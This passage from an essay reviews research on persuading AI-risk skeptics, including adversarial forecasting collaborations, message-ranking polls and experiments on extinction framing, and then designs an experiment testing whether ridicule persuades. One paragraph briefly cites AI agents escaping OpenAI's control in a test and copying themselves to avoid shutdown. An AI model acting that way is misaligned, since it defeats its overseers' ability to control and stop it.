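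Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. Two people are too few to show that experts became less worried, but the pattern is consistent with newcomers having less to defend and fewer counterarguments in mind.

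Attendees also became more confident, including some whose estimates didn't change. If a skeptic became more confident in an unchanged estimate, that would be entrenchment, even after a civil evening. Kestin and Soares don't give separate confidence figures for skeptics, but they report that attendees' initial estimates didn't significantly predict whose estimates changed.

### Extinction compared with other dangers

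An advocate may also lose an audience by choosing the wrong subject. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and a communications firm. They wrote three messages each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

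Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low ranking partly to people's reluctance to think about death. They didn't test that explanation, and participants may just have thought extinction less likely than losing a job.

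This method ranks messages without measuring their effects. A participant who finds all four persuasive still has to call one the least compelling, and nobody estimated AI risk before or after. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single one, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. The poll is better evidence about what might get the indifferent public to sign a petition than about what would change a skeptic's mind. It also predates the news of September 2026.

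Some skeptics object that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's extinction risk, immediate dangers or benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

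Reading headlines about extinction did not make people less concerned about AI's present harms, which worried them more than extinction did throughout. An advocate can therefore tell a skeptic like Marcus that a large survey found evidence against one version of the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. But a few headlines in a survey can't show whether years of coverage have diverted journalists or legislators.

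Hoes announced the result on social media by writing that people prioritize current threats "over sci-fi doom". In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong writer who takes the danger seriously called that phrase "beyond obnoxious and totally inappropriate" but still accepted the result. It was easy to accept, though, because it supported the writer's own side.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing wording on its own in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited articles about AI so that one version described it in human terms, such as "how they think", and another described the same facts in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to the opinions of the 718 readers.

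Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks. Afterward they thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they had less faith in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to extinction risk. The safety testing result is also less certain than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the second set tended to draw more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The question about society was the same both times, so it doesn't have this problem.

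Hou and colleagues suggest that content may matter more than style. That may be true of describing a machine as if it could think, but it doesn't follow for insults, because an insult is a statement about the reader.

### Civil argument between experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute got 22 people who disagreed about AI to spend eight weeks working out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes the results, which the institute published the following year. The 11 skeptics included nine superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The 11 worried participants were specialists, many of whom came through the effective altruism movement. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours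 on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

The worried group accounted for nearly all of the movement in percentage points, but each group's estimate changed by about a fifth of its starting value. The worried estimate was 250 times the skeptical one at the start and about 170 times at the end. The groups remained very far apart by either measure, and many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had moved.

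These skeptics remained unconvinced even though they could summarize the other side's arguments well. Wilson, by contrast, got the impression from talking to friends and family that skeptics would come round if they understood the case. These skeptics doubted that long chains of theoretical reasoning are a good guide to the future. They started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has often happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

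The two groups were closer on some questions than in their headline forecasts. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or well-being. Much of their disagreement was about timing. An advocate who called these skeptics complacent would have been wrong about what they believed, and many of them considered their own estimates worryingly high.

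*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier tournament that gave specialists and superforecasters incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion. Again, neither side materially changed the other's views. AI is not unusual in this. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers in other fields looked back on formal collaborations with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% called it complicated.

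Courtesy doesn't guarantee persuasion. These skeptics had time, good information and opponents who were trying to understand them, and they still hardly moved. Neither project had a rude group for comparison, so the results don't show that ridicule would work better. It might have achieved just as little and ended the conversations sooner. One commenter on the Institute's results concluded that an argument may not be strong enough if it can't move smart people with good forecasting records.

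The skeptics said they would be moved by demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as METR or a similar group finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The AI agents that escaped OpenAI's control during a test are closer to such a demonstration than another essay would be. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds, so an advocate might achieve more by convincing one respected superforecaster than by embarrassing ten. If the Institute questioned the same 22 people again, it could find out whether the events of 2026 have changed their minds when eight weeks of argument didn't.

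### What machine-learning researchers like to read

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated eight texts and talks on how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, himself a machine-learning researcher, ranked highest. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power ranked lowest, although Gates, Burns and many people in effective altruism think highly of it.

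The researchers complained about philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear, and asked for evidence and for authors from their own field. This fits the finding that people take criticism better from insiders. But 28 people is a small sample, and the ratings measured approval rather than persuasion. As a commenter pointed out, Steinhardt's posts spend little time on AI risk, and an article that never mentioned the subject could have been rated highest. Gates had also recorded the talk that came second.

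Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, later surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Those who knew least were also the least concerned. Teaching them more might therefore make them more worried. Or they may not have read about the danger because they consider it imaginary, in which case making them read about it could change little. The superforecasters in the Institute's project read a great deal and stayed skeptical. Field didn't assign anyone to read anything, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.

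### A direct test of mockery

All of this work leaves the original question open, but it does help with designing an experiment to answer it. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of five texts of equal length:

| Text | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Nothing about AI | Serves as the control |
| Civil | An argument that AI is dangerous, which says plainly that skeptics are wrong | Shows what the argument achieves without contempt |
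| Ridicule | The same argument, with sentences that make skeptics look laughable | Shows what ridicule adds or costs |
| Condemnation | The same argument, with sentences that call doubt blameworthy | Shows what moral blame adds or costs |
| Ridicule alone | The jokes without the argument | Shows whether ridicule persuades anyone by itself |

The civil texts would need some harmless filler to match the length of the mocking ones. Each version should also have a dozen or more variants, with different arguments and jokes, so that one bad joke can't decide the result. Language models make it practical to produce this many texts. Argyle et al. (2025) suggest using them to vary an argument while keeping tone, style and format the same, and researchers could also use them to keep the argument and vary the tone. A separate group should then confirm that the mocking texts come across as mocking and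 make the same factual claims as the civil ones.

At least two audiences matter: skeptics and people with no firm view. Researchers can tell them apart by asking, a week before an experiment, how likely people think a catastrophe is, how sure they are, and how much they have thought about it. In a 2023 survey, 26% of Americans disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons people gave in a follow-up. Asking for reasons again would help, since someone who thinks other dangers are more urgent may respond to mockery differently from someone who thinks the idea is absurd.

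These skeptics would be bystanders reading mockery of people like themselves. A second experiment could make skeptics the targets by having an AI answer each person's own reasons for doubt, either politely or condescendingly, as in the debates about conspiracy theories.

**How many people.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual 95% standard, researchers need about

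people per group = 15.7 ÷ (difference in SDs)².

Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD would take 15.7 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. Testing five texts would take 7,850 people, or 15,700 across two audiences. For comparison, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in four groups. The researchers decided beforehand that 0.15 SD was the smallest effect that would matter. The labels made people think less of a flattering chatbot but had little effect on how much they followed its advice, which is another reason to measure people's opinion of the speaker separately from their beliefs.

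Adjusting for people's answers to the first survey reduces the number of participants needed, because it accounts for differences in what they already believed. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed falls to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of the original, or about 800 people per group and 4,000 skeptics in total. Researchers would have to screen 16,000 people to find them if a quarter of adults qualify, and about 36,000 if only 11% do. Showing that mockery affects skeptics differently from everyone else, by 0.1 SD, would take twice as many people in each group.

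Even this many participants may be too few if the argument is weak. The texts in the AI Impacts poll moved estimates by 1.3 points, which is only 0.05 SD if the SD was around 25 points. Ridicule could then have eliminated the whole effect, and a test designed to detect a difference of 0.1 SD would probably have missed the loss. Researchers should first find a civil argument that reliably moves people by 0.2 SD or more.

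A 0-to-100 scale is a poor way to measure skeptics' estimates of AI risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can't lower it by 2 points, so a backfire would be almost impossible to detect, and a move from 0.10% to 0.12% would be lost in rounding. Researchers could let people answer "1 in 1,000" or "1 in a million", and add several statements to agree or disagree with. They should repeat the questions a month later and also ask about support for regulation. They should also offer a second article by the same writer and one by somebody else, to see whether readers have lost interest in the writer or in the subject.

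Participants must be free to stop reading without losing pay, and the researchers must question those who stop as well as those who finish. Earlier answers about AI risk won't help much to predict who stops, so this part needs the larger groups. With 800 people per group, researchers could reliably detect a fall in the share who finish from 60% to 53%. With 1,570 per group, they could reliably detect a fall from 60% to 55%.

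Participants would have to agree beforehand to read something that might offend them. This warning may weaken their reaction to the mockery and drive away the people most likely to take offense. Recording how many decline would at least show how large the second problem is.

Researchers should also run the same experiment in reverse, with a skeptic's argument that AI is safe and jokes about a "doomer cult" in place of jokes about deniers. If ridicule makes both sides less persuasive by about the same amount, the cause is probably how people respond to contempt. If it hurts one side more, researchers would need to find out whether that side has worse jokes, a weaker argument or a less popular view.
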